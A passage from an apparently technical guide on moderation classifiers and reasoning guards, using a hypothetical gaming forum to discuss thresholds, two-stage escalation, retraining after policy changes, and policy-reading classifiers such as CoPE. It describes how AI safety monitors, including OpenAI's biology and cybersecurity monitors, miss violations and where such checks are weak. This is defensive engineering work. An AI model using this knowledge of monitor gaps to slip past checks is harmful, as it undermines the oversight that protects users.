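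Tests on real labels also suggest that most safety verdicts can be reached with little reasoning. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* describes very simple rules fitted to the verdicts of five language models on content about drugs and weapons. Each rule flags a text if it contains certain concepts, alone or in combination, from a list of 483. The rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the models' verdicts and 91% of the dataset's own labels. The remaining verdicts may involve longer chains of reasoning, but they could equally depend on concepts missing from the list or on inconsistent labelling.

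A forum that suspects its student struggles with serial reasoning can test it on posts that differ only in the number of dependent steps, such as threads with one, three and six account trades. If the student falls further behind the teacher with each added trade, the forum should train it on more of the longer threads. If the gap then closes, the cause was missing data. If the gap remains after many more examples, the student probably lacks the depth for the task, and the forum needs to keep a reasoning guard for those posts.

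## Setting the threshold and sending uncertain cases back to the reasoning guard

The forum needs to pick a threshold before it can use a student's score to decide what to remove. Researchers often test guards at a threshold of 0.5, but violations are so rare in live traffic that even a 2% false-positive rate can make most removals wrong. Chegini and colleagues argue that deployed guards often have to keep this rate below 1%.

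### Choosing a threshold on held-out posts

The forum should set the threshold using recent posts that the student didn't train on. Suppose it draws 10,000 at random, of which about 9,900 are harmless. A false-positive rate of 1% allows 99 harmless posts to be flagged. The forum sorts the posts by score, and moderators read down from the highest until they reach the hundredth harmless post. The threshold goes just above that post's score. If 60 violations rank above that post, the moderators have read only 160 posts.

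With 9,900 harmless posts, the true false-positive rate will probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%. With 900, the range widens to about 0.5% to 1.9%. Recall needs a separate measurement, because a random sample of this size contains only about 100 violations, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points.

The student's score usually overstates the probability that a live post breaks the policy, because builders add likely violations to the training data. If 20% of training posts and 1% of live posts are violations, a live post that scores 0.6 has only about a 6% chance of being a violation. The inflated scores don't affect recall at 1% false positives, which depends only on how the scores rank the posts.

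The 1% limit is itself a convention. If a wrong removal costs C_wrong, a missed violation costs C_miss, and p is the true probability of a violation, removing the post is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

A forum that considers one wrong removal as bad as four missed cheat adverts should remove a post only if its score is above 0.8. If a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, as it might be for help with biological weapons, the threshold falls to about 0.001.

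### Apple's comparison with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested whether reasoning helps when few false positives are acceptable. They used nine test sets for safety detection, where a model judges whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply is safe. They used another six for hallucination detection, where a model judges whether an answer is faithful to the documents supplied with the question.

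Five of the eleven models were general-purpose models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and three were reasoning models. The other three had special training. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that the team trained on the GuardReasoner corpus, and two were hallucination detectors called Lynx. The software calculated each score from the probabilities of the two possible verdicts, either immediately or after the model had written its reasoning.

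These are the average results in percent for the Llama model trained on the GuardReasoner corpus:

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6 | 76.9 |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 3.7 | 19.8 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 46.0 | 62.6 |

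Reasoning raised accuracy by almost 4 points, but at 1% false positives it cut recall by about two thirds. The accuracy gain is also less useful to a forum that sets its own threshold. On OpenAI's moderation set, reasoning raised accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered the AUC from 0.950 to 0.921. The model ranked the texts better without reasoning, but its accuracy was lower because 0.5 was a bad threshold for its scores.

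Reasoning helped more clearly in hallucination detection. It raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Lynx from 71.9% to 83.0% and its AUC from 0.843 to 0.876. But it lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 46.5% to 35.4%, although recall at a 5% rate was slightly higher with reasoning.

The loss varied a lot between models. On the safety tests, recall at 1% false positives fell from 31.7% to 8.1% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. For the general-purpose Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, it fell by only about 2 points. A forum should measure its own teacher at a low false-positive rate instead of assuming a loss as large as the one in the table.

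### How mistakes come to look certain

To see where the confidence comes from, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and read the verdict probabilities. In one ToxicChat example, the model's probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% initially to 99% by the end of its reasoning. The average probability also rose steadily across all harmless texts that a model wrongly flagged. Some of that rise would appear in any case, because selecting only flagged texts guarantees a final average above 0.5. But confidence also rose across the full set of scores. Many of the scores read immediately were between 0.3 and 0.7, while those read after reasoning clustered near 0 and 1.

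Reasoning can therefore correct many mistakes and still reduce recall. In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered immediately. Reasoning corrected 705 of these verdicts and introduced 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. (In this model, reasoning often changed the verdict, contrary to Na's account of reasoning as a justification written after the fact.) But the remaining false alarms can score as high as real violations.

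Suppose a reasoning guard flags 85 of the forum's 100 test violations and 20 of its 900 harmless posts, all with a score of 0.99. To cut false positives to nine, or 1%, the forum has to raise the threshold above 0.99, and the guard then catches no violations. A direct-label classifier might flag 75 violations and 40 harmless posts at a threshold of 0.5. If 50 of those violations and nine of those harmless posts score above 0.8, raising the threshold to 0.8 gives 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

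Na found a similar difference between LeanGuard, the label-only encoder, and a reasoning guard. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of violations and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na used LeanGuard's probability of harm and the reasoning guard's probability of the "harmful" verdict token as their scores. Rescaling the reasoning guard's scores can't close the gap, because it doesn't change their ranking. The two guards differ in architecture, so this comparison alone doesn't show that reasoning causes the gap. The Apple result makes that explanation more convincing because it compares the same model with and without reasoning.

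### Getting a better score from a reasoning guard

Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem. When QwQ-32B rated its confidence from 0 to 100, average recall at 1% false positives was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Scores from the verdict tokens gave 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. On several test sets, the stated confidence gave zero recall. Chegini and colleagues suggest that models use too few distinct values, which leaves many texts with the same score.

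Instructing the model to answer "unsafe" only when it was at least 90% certain worked better. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. Even so, reasoning generally still performed worse than answering immediately.

Averaging the scores from before and after reasoning can separate texts that have the same score after reasoning. Suppose a harmless post scores 0.35 before reasoning and 0.99 after, while a violation scores 0.80 and 0.99. The averages are 0.67 and about 0.90, so a threshold can separate them. Chegini and colleagues present this method mainly for hallucination detection. At a 1% false positive rate on questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B detected 26.6% of unfaithful answers without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning did well on this set because it produced few false alarms to begin with.

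The gains on the safety tests were small. For three of the five general-purpose models, recall was up to 1.3 points higher with the average score than with the better single score, and for the other two it was lower. Averaging also requires the model to write its reasoning, so it can improve a teacher's scores but can't replace a fast student.

### Implications for soft labels

These results suggest that a probability read after reasoning makes a poor soft label, although neither study trained a student on such probabilities. For the go-between post, the teacher might give 0.98 after a run that ends in "violation" and 0.03 after one that ends in "no violation". Either number adds almost nothing to the verdict. If six of ten runs end in "violation", the average is

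$$0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.03 = 0.60$$

which equals the vote share. A builder who wants a soft label from a reasoning guard may therefore do better to run it several times and count the verdicts.

Vote shares won't help with most posts, though, because repeated runs nearly always agree. But a student can produce useful scores without soft labels. LeanGuard trained on hard labels and still ranked texts much better than the reasoning guard. When the teacher gives conflicting verdicts on similar posts, the student learns to give those posts an intermediate score. A student that learns only from the teacher's verdicts therefore doesn't necessarily pick up its overconfidence.

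### Passing doubtful posts to the teacher

The forum can keep the reasoning guard in service and let the student decide which posts it reads. In the simplest version, the student has a low threshold, anything above it goes to the reasoning guard, and the reasoning guard makes the final decision. Alternatively, the student can remove obvious violations itself and pass on only the posts with middling scores. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) states this rule as passing an input on when

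$$\tau < \sigma(s) < 1-\tau$$

where σ(s) is the first model's score between 0 and 1. With τ at 0.1, the student would decide by itself below 0.1 and above 0.9. If the best threshold for removals is far from 0.5, the band has to move with it, as *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) points out. In the same work's tests of a three-stage system, a narrower band sent fewer texts to the expensive last stage but let more violations through.

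The band of uncertain cases can be wide. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a 147-million-parameter encoder that sends uncertain texts to an 8-billion-parameter guard. At an escalation threshold of 0.95, the encoder sent 43% of prompts and 35% of responses to the guard, and F1 was 77.4 for prompts and 65.0 for responses. At 0.99, it sent 62% and 58%, and F1 rose to 81.1 and 70.2. These figures come from a hard multilingual benchmark, so the encoder would probably send far fewer texts from a forum with mostly harmless English posts.

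A band also requires scores that match real probabilities. Inflated scores can push harmless posts into the band, and overconfident ones can keep doubtful posts out of it. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) finds that earlier two-stage guards rarely address this. It uses validation data to correct the scores before deciding which posts to send to the second stage.

### A million posts

Suppose the forum receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are violations. At its low threshold, the student has 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The teacher flags 90% of the violations and 10% of the harmless posts it receives.

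| | Violations | Harmless posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Passed on by the student | 9,800 | 49,500 | 59,300 |
| Removed by the teacher | 8,820 | 4,950 | 13,770 |

The combined system has 88.2% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, and 64% of its removals are correct. The teacher alone would catch 9,000 violations, slightly more than the combined system, but would also remove 99,000 harmless posts. Adding the student improves precision because the system removes a harmless post only if both models wrongly flag it.

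Only 5.9% of the posts go to the teacher. If one teacher run takes as much compute as fifty student runs, the average post takes as much compute as 1 + 0.0593 × 50, or about 4, student runs. This is about one-twelfth of the compute needed to run the teacher on every post.

The weak point in this calculation is the teacher's 10% false-positive rate, because the 49,500 harmless posts that reach the teacher are the ones most like violations. If the teacher wrongly flags 30% of them, the combined false-positive rate is 1.5% and only 37% of removals are correct. A higher rate is more likely with a distilled student, which learned from the teacher and probably shares many of its mistakes. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* reports that only 23% of errors overlapped between two unrelated types of classifier, but a student's errors may overlap more with its teacher's. The forum should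 therefore measure the teacher's accuracy on the posts that the student passes on.

These posts also have a score from each model. The forum could average the two scores and set the final threshold on the average, much as Chegini and colleagues averaged one model's scores. They didn't test averaging scores from two different models, but it would require no extra computing.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

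OpenAI uses this arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall find content in these domains, and OpenAI's Safety Reasoner then reviews it. The company often begins a launch with a strict policy and a lot of computing power for this review (the highest reported share is the 16% mentioned earlier), then adjusts the policy as it learns about the risks.

In the monitor for GPT-5, released in August 2025, the first stage is a topic classifier that decides only whether a conversation is about biology. A reasoning model then decides whether the content belongs to a dangerous category. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, describes the same design for cybersecurity. OpenAI tested the cybersecurity topic classifier on a sample representing real traffic, with model-generated labels, and set the threshold to give at least 90% recall.

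The table combines those figures with the ones that OpenAI published for GPT-5.

| Monitor | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, topic classifier | 96.0 | 73.7 |
| Biology, reasoning stage | 83.8 | 64.7 |
| Cybersecurity, topic classifier | over 90 | not given |
| Cybersecurity, reasoning stage, prompts | 77.8 | 37.1 |
| Cybersecurity, reasoning stage, responses | 88.8 | 24.1 |

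The figures for the reasoning stages probably understate performance on ordinary traffic, because the test examples were deliberately difficult and included borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI also favored high recall over precision, and about three in four flags on the difficult cybersecurity responses were wrong. That may be acceptable when a miss could help someone attack a power grid, but a gaming forum that was wrong this often would lose its members. In 2,151 hours of testing, specialists also found 132 outputs that the reasoning stage should have blocked but didn't, so its decisions can't be treated as final.

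To avoid delays, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user sees the content immediately and OpenAI can still intervene if the review finds a problem. By March 2026, OpenAI was also blocking individual messages asynchronously for some users of GPT-5.4. If the forum did this, a post would appear at once and might disappear a few seconds later. This is fine for a cheat advert, but the forum should hold back a post that may reveal someone's home address until the review finishes.

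OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer version whose first stage has several topic classifiers, some of which monitor the chatbot's internal activations. If any classifier flags the content, it goes to a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. This raises recall because a harmful message escapes review only if every classifier misses it, but it also sends more harmless content for review. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can pause a reply while the system checks it.

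### Violations the student never passes on

The teacher can correct the student only on the posts it receives. In the earlier test of 600 ambiguous posts, the student was right on 68% and the teacher on 80%. They disagreed on 108 posts, of which the teacher got 90 right and the student 18. If half of each group reaches the teacher, the combined system gains 45 correct verdicts and loses 9, which raises its accuracy to 74%. With the baseline at 65%, the system then keeps 60% of the gap between the baseline and the teacher, up from 20% for the student alone. If the student is confident on all 108 posts, none of them reach the teacher and the share stays at 20%.

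A student can easily give a confident score to a post that is hard for its teacher. It may have been trained on majority-vote labels, which hide disagreement among the teacher's answers, or on data that left out ambiguous posts. A go-between post that offers no product and names no price may then be mistaken for ordinary discussion and score 0.03. That is far below any reasonable threshold for review, so the post never reaches the reasoning guard, even though posts of this kind need the guard most.

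Overall recall can stay high despite this failure. In the example of a million posts, the student misses 200 of the 10,000 violations. Suppose 300 of the violations are go-between posts, including all 200 that the student misses. The teacher then receives the other 100 go-between posts and catches 90, so recall is 30% on go-between posts but still 88.2% overall.

Random checks are an inefficient way to find the violations the student misses. If the forum sends the teacher a random 1% of the posts the student would have let through, the teacher runs about 9,400 more times, and on average only two of those posts are violations. The teacher would also wrongly flag about 940 harmless posts at its 10% error rate.

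*SafeRoute* (2025) uses a more targeted method, a separate classifier that chooses between two guards. It learns from examples that the larger guard gets right and the smaller one gets wrong, so it can send a post to the larger guard even when the smaller one is confident. The forum already has 90 such examples, the ambiguous posts that only its teacher got right, but would need many more to train a reliable router. A router trained this way will also miss kinds of error that nobody has found yet.

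For a single rule, it is probably safer to use a topic classifier, as OpenAI does, to choose which posts the reasoning guard reads. The go-between post is plainly about cheats, even though it is hard to say whether it breaks the policy. If 8% of the forum's posts are about cheats, the reasoning guard would read about 80,000 posts per million instead of 59,300, including nearly all the posts from go-betweens. The topic classifier would need to see the thread as well, or it would miss replies like "still available, same price".

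## Relabelling and retraining after a policy change

The forum now bans links to free cheats, as its moderators had planned. The student is never given the policy, so it keeps applying the old one until the forum retrains it. Most posts have the same label under both policies, so using the old policy causes errors only on posts whose correct label has changed.

Suppose a share f of posts flips. Under the old policy, the student was right on a fraction a of the other posts and a fraction b of the ones that flip. With only two labels, each correct verdict on a flipped post is now wrong, so the student's accuracy under the new policy is

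$$(1-f)\,a + f\,(1-b)$$

If f is 2%, a is 95% and b is 90%, overall accuracy falls only from 94.9% to 93.3%, even though the student is now wrong on nine out of ten flipped posts. A student that had learned the old rule better would get even more of them wrong.

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a larger change at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Moderators sorted 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women into four levels of risk. Safety experts then wrote four exemptions, including one for legal education and one for factual discussion of a single person, and these changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A fine-tuned language model's average recall dropped from 76.6% to 65.6%, and its precision from 77.2% to 65.1%.

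Lu and colleagues don't state whether they retrained this model on the new labels, but they probably didn't. If a model was right on 76.6% of posts and never changed, the 80% of posts that kept their labels would give it 61.3 points, and flipped posts that it used to get wrong could add at most 4.7 more. An unchanged model would therefore score between 61% and 66%, and the fine-tuned model's score falls in that range. This estimate is rough because average recall is not quite the same as accuracy. The drop probably happened because the model wasn't retrained, so it is little evidence of how well retraining works.

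### Moved lines, new categories and removed rules

The ban on links to free cheats extends an existing rule. The forum's stored posts already include many about cheats, and the student can recognise the topic, so most of the work is relabelling.

Adding a new category takes more than relabelling stored posts. If the forum bans adverts for gambling sites, its stored posts may contain hardly any, because it built the collection by searching for cheats. The forum then has to find or write new examples for the teacher to label.

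Removing a rule is easy if the student has a separate head for it that the forum can switch off. It is harder if the training data has only an overall "violation" label, because a post advertising cheats may also break another rule, such as the one against slurs. The forum can avoid this by storing which rules each post broke along with the verdict.

A platform may replace a rule with a narrower one. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta agreed to end its blanket ban on the Arabic word "shaheed" and take a more nuanced approach. A classifier trained under a blanket ban will probably treat the word as evidence of a violation. Correcting this requires many harmless posts that contain the word, but the platform has been removing those posts. If it deleted them permanently, it may have few left to train on.

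### Finding the labels that flip

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), drawing on experience at Spotify, reports that relabelling old data is often impractical when people do the labelling. A teacher model makes it routine. Suppose the forum has stored 50,000 posts. It runs the teacher on all of them under the new policy and compares the verdicts with those under the old one. If it has changed teachers since the last labelling run, it should run the new teacher under both policies. Otherwise it can't tell whether a verdict changed because of the new teacher or the new policy.

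Some verdicts will flip by chance. In Na's follow-up study, two runs of a reasoning guard under the same policy disagreed on 2.5% of texts. At that rate, 1,250 of the forum's posts would flip, about 625 in each direction, because chance flips are equally common both ways. The new rule only bans more, so it can't cause flips to "no violation". If the forum finds 2,125 posts newly flagged and 625 newly passed, the rule probably accounts for about 1,500 of the new flags.

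Rewording the policy can cause further flips. Palla and colleagues warn that even using bullet points instead of paragraphs can affect a language model's output. The forum should therefore leave the old text unchanged and add only the new rule. It can then run the teacher three more times under each policy on the 2,750 posts that flipped. Posts that flip consistently get the new label, and the rest go to the moderators as ambiguous cases.

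*CoPE* (2025) describes a similar shortcut for building training data. A language model wrote an alternative version of a policy, software labelled the same content under both versions, and the team reviewed by hand only the items whose labels differed. This saves a lot of work, but it can't reveal mistakes that the teacher makes under both versions. For example, if the teacher wrongly passes posts from go-betweens under both, nobody will review those posts. The moderators should also check a random sample of posts whose labels didn't change.

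### New examples near the changed line

The student also needs examples from just either side of the new policy boundary, such as a link to a free aimbot and a link to a free texture pack. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google Ads finds such pairs. A language model labels a large set of adverts, and software groups the adverts within each label by similarity. Where a group of supposed violations overlaps with a group of harmless adverts, the software picks the closest pairs with opposite labels and sends them to experts. The model is trained on some of the experts' labels and tested on others, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

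A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts more closely when trained on 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples than when trained on about 100,000 crowd labels. A model with 1.8 billion parameters did not improve. For the larger model, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one.

The comparison gave the new method two advantages. The crowd labels were poor, with a kappa of only 0.59 and 0.41 against the experts. The test examples were also selected the same way as the new training examples, so they covered the kind of close call that only the new model had been trained on. Krause and Chang add that the method reliably beats crowd labels only when experts agree with each other at a kappa above 0.8. Even so, most forums can afford a few hundred careful labels for borderline posts. If live traffic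 doesn't contain enough suitable posts, a generator like BARRED can write more from the new rule.

### Retraining and testing

The new labels have to replace the old ones. If the forum adds 1,500 relabelled copies to the data, each flipped post appears once as harmless and once as a violation, and the student learns to score it around 0.5. Training only on the flipped posts is also risky. They are all violations that link to cheats, so a student could fit them perfectly by flagging every link. Retraining on the whole corrected set is safer.

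The test should separate the flipped posts from the unflipped ones, and the unflipped posts near the line from the rest. These invented results show why:

| Posts | Share of traffic | Old student (% right) | Retrained student (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 1% | 8 | 84 |
| Unflipped, near the line | 4% | 93 | 81 |
| All others | 95% | 95 | 95 |

Overall accuracy rises by only 0.3 points, from 94.0% to 94.3%. In a million posts, the retrained student gets 7,600 more flipped posts right, but it also makes 4,800 new mistakes on borderline posts, such as links to texture packs. Training on more examples of harmless borderline posts would probably fix this. The forum also has to set the threshold again, because a retrained student's scores may be higher or lower overall than the old student's.

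### Covering the traffic in the meantime

The forum can keep using the old student while it prepares the new one, as long as the teacher checks the posts that the change affects. If the forum has lifted a ban, the old student's errors are all among the posts it flags, so the teacher only has to confirm removals. If the forum has tightened a rule, the errors are among the posts the student passes, which is nearly everything. In that case, a topic classifier can narrow the search to the 8% of posts about cheats.

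Google has tried another stopgap, in which a language model looks up similar labelled examples before it judges an advert. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lets Google enforce rules against new kinds of violation in "O(1) days", meaning a few days.

### How quickly can a new policy take effect?

OpenAI reports that it can update Safety Reasoner's policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. Na argues that retraining label-only students takes fewer resources than retraining reasoning guards because the students need no new traces. The two claims are compatible because Na's applies only to reasoning guards with a policy trained into their weights.

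Na's saving is also small for a forum that uses a reasoning guard to label posts. The guard already produces traces with its verdicts, and only the posts near the change need new ones. The saving is larger when people write the labels and a separate model would have to explain them. Na didn't test either kind of guard on a policy change, but the encoder scored well with a quarter of the training data, which suggests that it could manage with fewer new labels.

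OpenAI's claim is almost certainly true of the time until the first verdict, since editing a prompt takes minutes. Before the forum can trust those verdicts, however, it has to check that the model has understood the policy, which, as Palla and colleagues point out, often means comparing the model's decisions with human labels. A classifier needs the same check. It also needs relabelling and training, which takes between two minutes and sixteen hours for the designs described earlier. If the moderators need a week to label their test posts, a reasoning guard may be ready about a day sooner than a classifier.

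Platforms have published little that would settle the question. Meta (2021) reports that it reworked its nudity detection after recommendations from the Oversight Board, to make it better at leaving up health-related images such as breast cancer campaigns. The policy already allowed these images, so Meta was correcting the classifier more than responding to a new rule. In an April 2026 update to its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), Meta writes that it generally updates the training data for its hateful-conduct classifier every day and reviews the data when the policy changes. The training data will also include decisions made by Meta's more advanced AI, which is a form of label distillation in a large live system. Neither account gives the time or cost of retraining.

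Google says its older models for screening adverts often needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of violating examples. Krause and Chang write that in the worst case a policy change requires a completely new dataset, which is why they tried to use only a few hundred labels. They don't report how long a round of labelling and retraining takes, or what the experts cost. No platform or laboratory seems to have published both the time and the cost for a particular policy change.

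### When retraining pays for itself

Without published costs, invented prices can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose the teacher costs $0.0005 per post and the student $0.000005. The forum relabels 50,000 posts, which costs $25, and spends $2,000 on human checks. If the alternative is to have the teacher read every post, the number of days needed to recover the cost is

$$\text{days} = \frac{\text{relabelling} + \text{human checks}}{\text{posts per day} \times (\text{teacher price} - \text{student price})}$$

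| Posts per day | Daily savings | Days to recover $2,025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $495 | 4 |
| 100,000 | $49.50 | 41 |
| 10,000 | $4.95 | 409 |

A forum with a million posts a day recovers the cost of relabelling and retraining within a week. A forum with 10,000 posts a day would need more than a year, and the policy may well have changed again by then. The smaller forum should instead use the teacher to classify every post, which costs $5 a day.

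Human checks make up 99% of the bill, so a cheaper teacher would hardly change the cost of an update. But it would make the student less worthwhile, because the forum would save less on each post the student handles. Some of the checks are necessary whichever guard the forum uses. If the forum would spend half of the $2,000 on testing the teacher under the new policy anyway, retraining only has to recover $1,025, which takes about two days at a million posts a day. Another $2,000 for engineers' time would double the original payback time from four days to eight.

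The result depends even more on what the forum would do instead of retraining. It could leave the old student in place and keep sending posts about cheats to the teacher, which costs $40 a day for 80,000 posts. Retraining would then save only $40 a day, so it would take about 51 days to pay off, even at a million posts a day.

Policies change at very different rates. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* records 35 policy updates in 2025, or about one every ten days. These covered many kinds of advert, so a classifier for any one kind probably faced far fewer. If a single classifier needed new labels every ten days, retraining it each time would cost less than running the teacher on a million posts a day, but more than running the teacher only on the affected topic. A forum in that position could let the teacher handle the affected topic for a couple of months, then relabel once for all the changes.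 This comparison leaves out the harm from wrong verdicts, which could outweigh these costs if the student is much less accurate than the teacher on the affected posts.

### Changing a memory instead of the weights

Some systems avoid retraining by storing policy information outside the model. Lu and colleagues' proposed system, CaseLaw, stores 40,000 past posts with their labels. For each new post, it finds the 16 most similar cases and chooses the label by a vote among those that are similar enough. After a policy change, moderators find the affected cases by keyword and similarity searches and edit their labels. After the change at Xiaohongshu, average recall fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%.

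This avoids the training run but still requires relabelling. If the flipped posts were spread evenly over the data, the library needed about 8,000 new labels, and a forum with that many labels could also retrain a student. CaseLaw isn't fast either, because a language model first has to write a summary of every post, including a main claim of 150 to 200 words.

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) builds the memory from far fewer corrections. Its guard is a general-purpose language model that never changes. When users report a wrong verdict, the system stores the case with the corrected label, and at the end of each day a stronger model turns the new reports into at most three general rules. For the forum, one rule might be that links to free texture packs are allowed. Where similar cases have opposite labels, the system also writes narrow rules that describe what separates them.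 The guard receives each new case together with the most relevant rules.

A general rule based on one or two reports could easily be wrong, so the guard doesn't see it until enough evidence supports it. For a rule with s later or original cases in its favour and c against it, Kim and colleagues calculate a cautious estimate of its reliability:

$$\text{confidence} = Q_{0.05}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\;1+c)\big)$$

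The rule's true accuracy exceeds this value with 95% probability, if every accuracy was equally likely beforehand. With s supporting cases and none against, the value is 0.05^(1/(s+1)). The system uses a rule only if this value is at least 0.55. Four supporting cases give 0.549 and five give 0.607, so a rule with no cases against it needs at least five supporting cases.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on two sets of privacy decisions and one of harmful requests to AI agents. They simulated five to ten days of use with 50 or 60 cases a day, and the guard received corrections only for its own mistakes. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard, average macro-F1 on separate test cases rose from 0.818 without memory to 0.962 on the last day. A version with only general rules and no confidence test reached about 0.93. When the researchers reversed 20% of the corrections at random, the full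 system still scored 0.917, compared with 0.854 without the confidence test.

These gains are large, given that each test probably used fewer than a hundred corrections. Real feedback would be less balanced. Forum members will complain when the guard removes a harmless post, but those who want free cheats won't report a link it missed, so the memory would fill up with reasons to allow posts. The method also needs a guard that can read the rules, so it can't update a conventional student directly, but it could keep the teacher up to date between relabelling runs.

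The simulations also never changed the policy halfway through. A guard whose memory is full of evidence for an old policy may be slow to adapt to a new one. Kim and colleagues print one rule, which allows people in confidential roles to share public information, that had 170 cases for it and 2 against. If a new policy reversed that rule, it would take roughly 110 more cases against it to bring its confidence below 0.55. The forum would have to delete such rules itself on the day it changed the policy, which it could do because they are written in plain language.

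## Fast classifiers that read the policy at run time

Retraining replaces one set of memorised rules with another. A builder can instead train a student once to apply whatever rules it receives. Such a policy-reading classifier takes the policy and the post together and still answers in one token. When the forum bans links to free cheats, it adds a sentence to the input, much as it would with a reasoning guard. The training loss changes only slightly:

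$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid p, x)$$

Here x is the post, y is the verdict, and p, the only new term, is the text of the policy. Distillation trains the classifier to apply a policy rather than to reproduce the teacher's verdicts under one policy.

### Making the student use the policy

Putting the policy in the input doesn't guarantee that the student will use it. If every training example comes with the same policy, the posts alone are enough to predict the labels. Using several policies helps only if they disagree. Suppose the forum labels a post under ten policies and it breaks a share q of them. The lowest average loss a student can reach on that post without using the policy is

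$$-\,[\,q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)\,]$$

If a post breaks nine of the ten policies, a student that doesn't read them can still be right 90% of the time by always answering "violation", and the lowest loss it can reach is 0.33. If the post breaks five, the lowest loss is 0.69 and the student can only guess. Reading the policies therefore helps the student more when the post breaks closer to half of them.

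*CoPE*, from the company Zentropi and researchers at Stanford, turns this into a method called contradictory example training. Each training example has a policy, a text and a label, and the same text appears again with the opposite label under another policy. One hate-speech policy might ban even slight insults to many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A student that relies on a general sense of what hate speech looks like will get many of these examples wrong.

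The policies cover hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and rudeness towards other participants. For each topic, the team wrote a moderate policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. On some topics, the team then made three to five small edits to each of the five versions, such as dropping one protected group and changing nothing else. That gives 15 to 25 policies for the topic, each with its own labels for the same texts. The small edits are important because moderators usually make small changes to live policies.

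### Labelling under two wordings

The team could not label all the data by hand, so it used SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4 that reasons through a text in several passes. CoPE is therefore distilled from a reasoning teacher's labels, with some human correction, and is not trained on the teacher's reasoning.

Claude 3 Opus reworded the policy, and the software labelled texts under both wordings. People reviewed only the texts whose two labels differed. After each review, the team clarified the policy and repeated the cycle until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

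On the forum, one wording of the policy might say that members may not sell cheats, and the other that nobody may offer cheats for money. If the go-between post breaks only one version, the moderators have found the gap in their policy before any student model trains on it.

This procedure deliberately removes ambiguity. The team wanted policies that people apply with an agreement of at least 0.9 F1, and it avoided criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. CoPE's results therefore provide little evidence about posts on which careful judges disagree under the same policy. But once the policy's owner has decided such a case, they can easily add the decision to the policy that the classifier reads. For example, the forum can add that offering to put a buyer in touch with a seller counts as selling, since such an offer is visible in the post.

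### CoPE's results and speed

The first CoPE model has 9 billion parameters and is built on Google's Gemma 2. The team tested it on texts and policy variants kept out of training. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (own test) | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech (public ETHOS test) | 84 | 84 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
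| Harassment | 73 | 30 |

The harassment result reflects how strictly the models flag content more than how well they understand the policy. GPT-4o made no false alarms there but caught only 17% of violations, so a lower threshold for flagging might have closed much of the gap. The two models tied on ETHOS, the public test in the table. Two guards with fixed categories scored 82 and 83 on it, so it barely tests whether a model can follow an unusual policy.

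CoPE answers in under 200 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100. That is much faster than a guard that writes several hundred tokens, but it may be several times slower than the fastest one-token guards.

### The 2026 successor

Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, released in 2026, is based on a version of Gemma 4 with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. It also answers with a single token. Its average F1 over the seven topics is 0.81, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, both of which reason before answering.

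| Topic | CoPE-B, one pass | GPT-5.4, reasoning | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Harassment | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Sexual content | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
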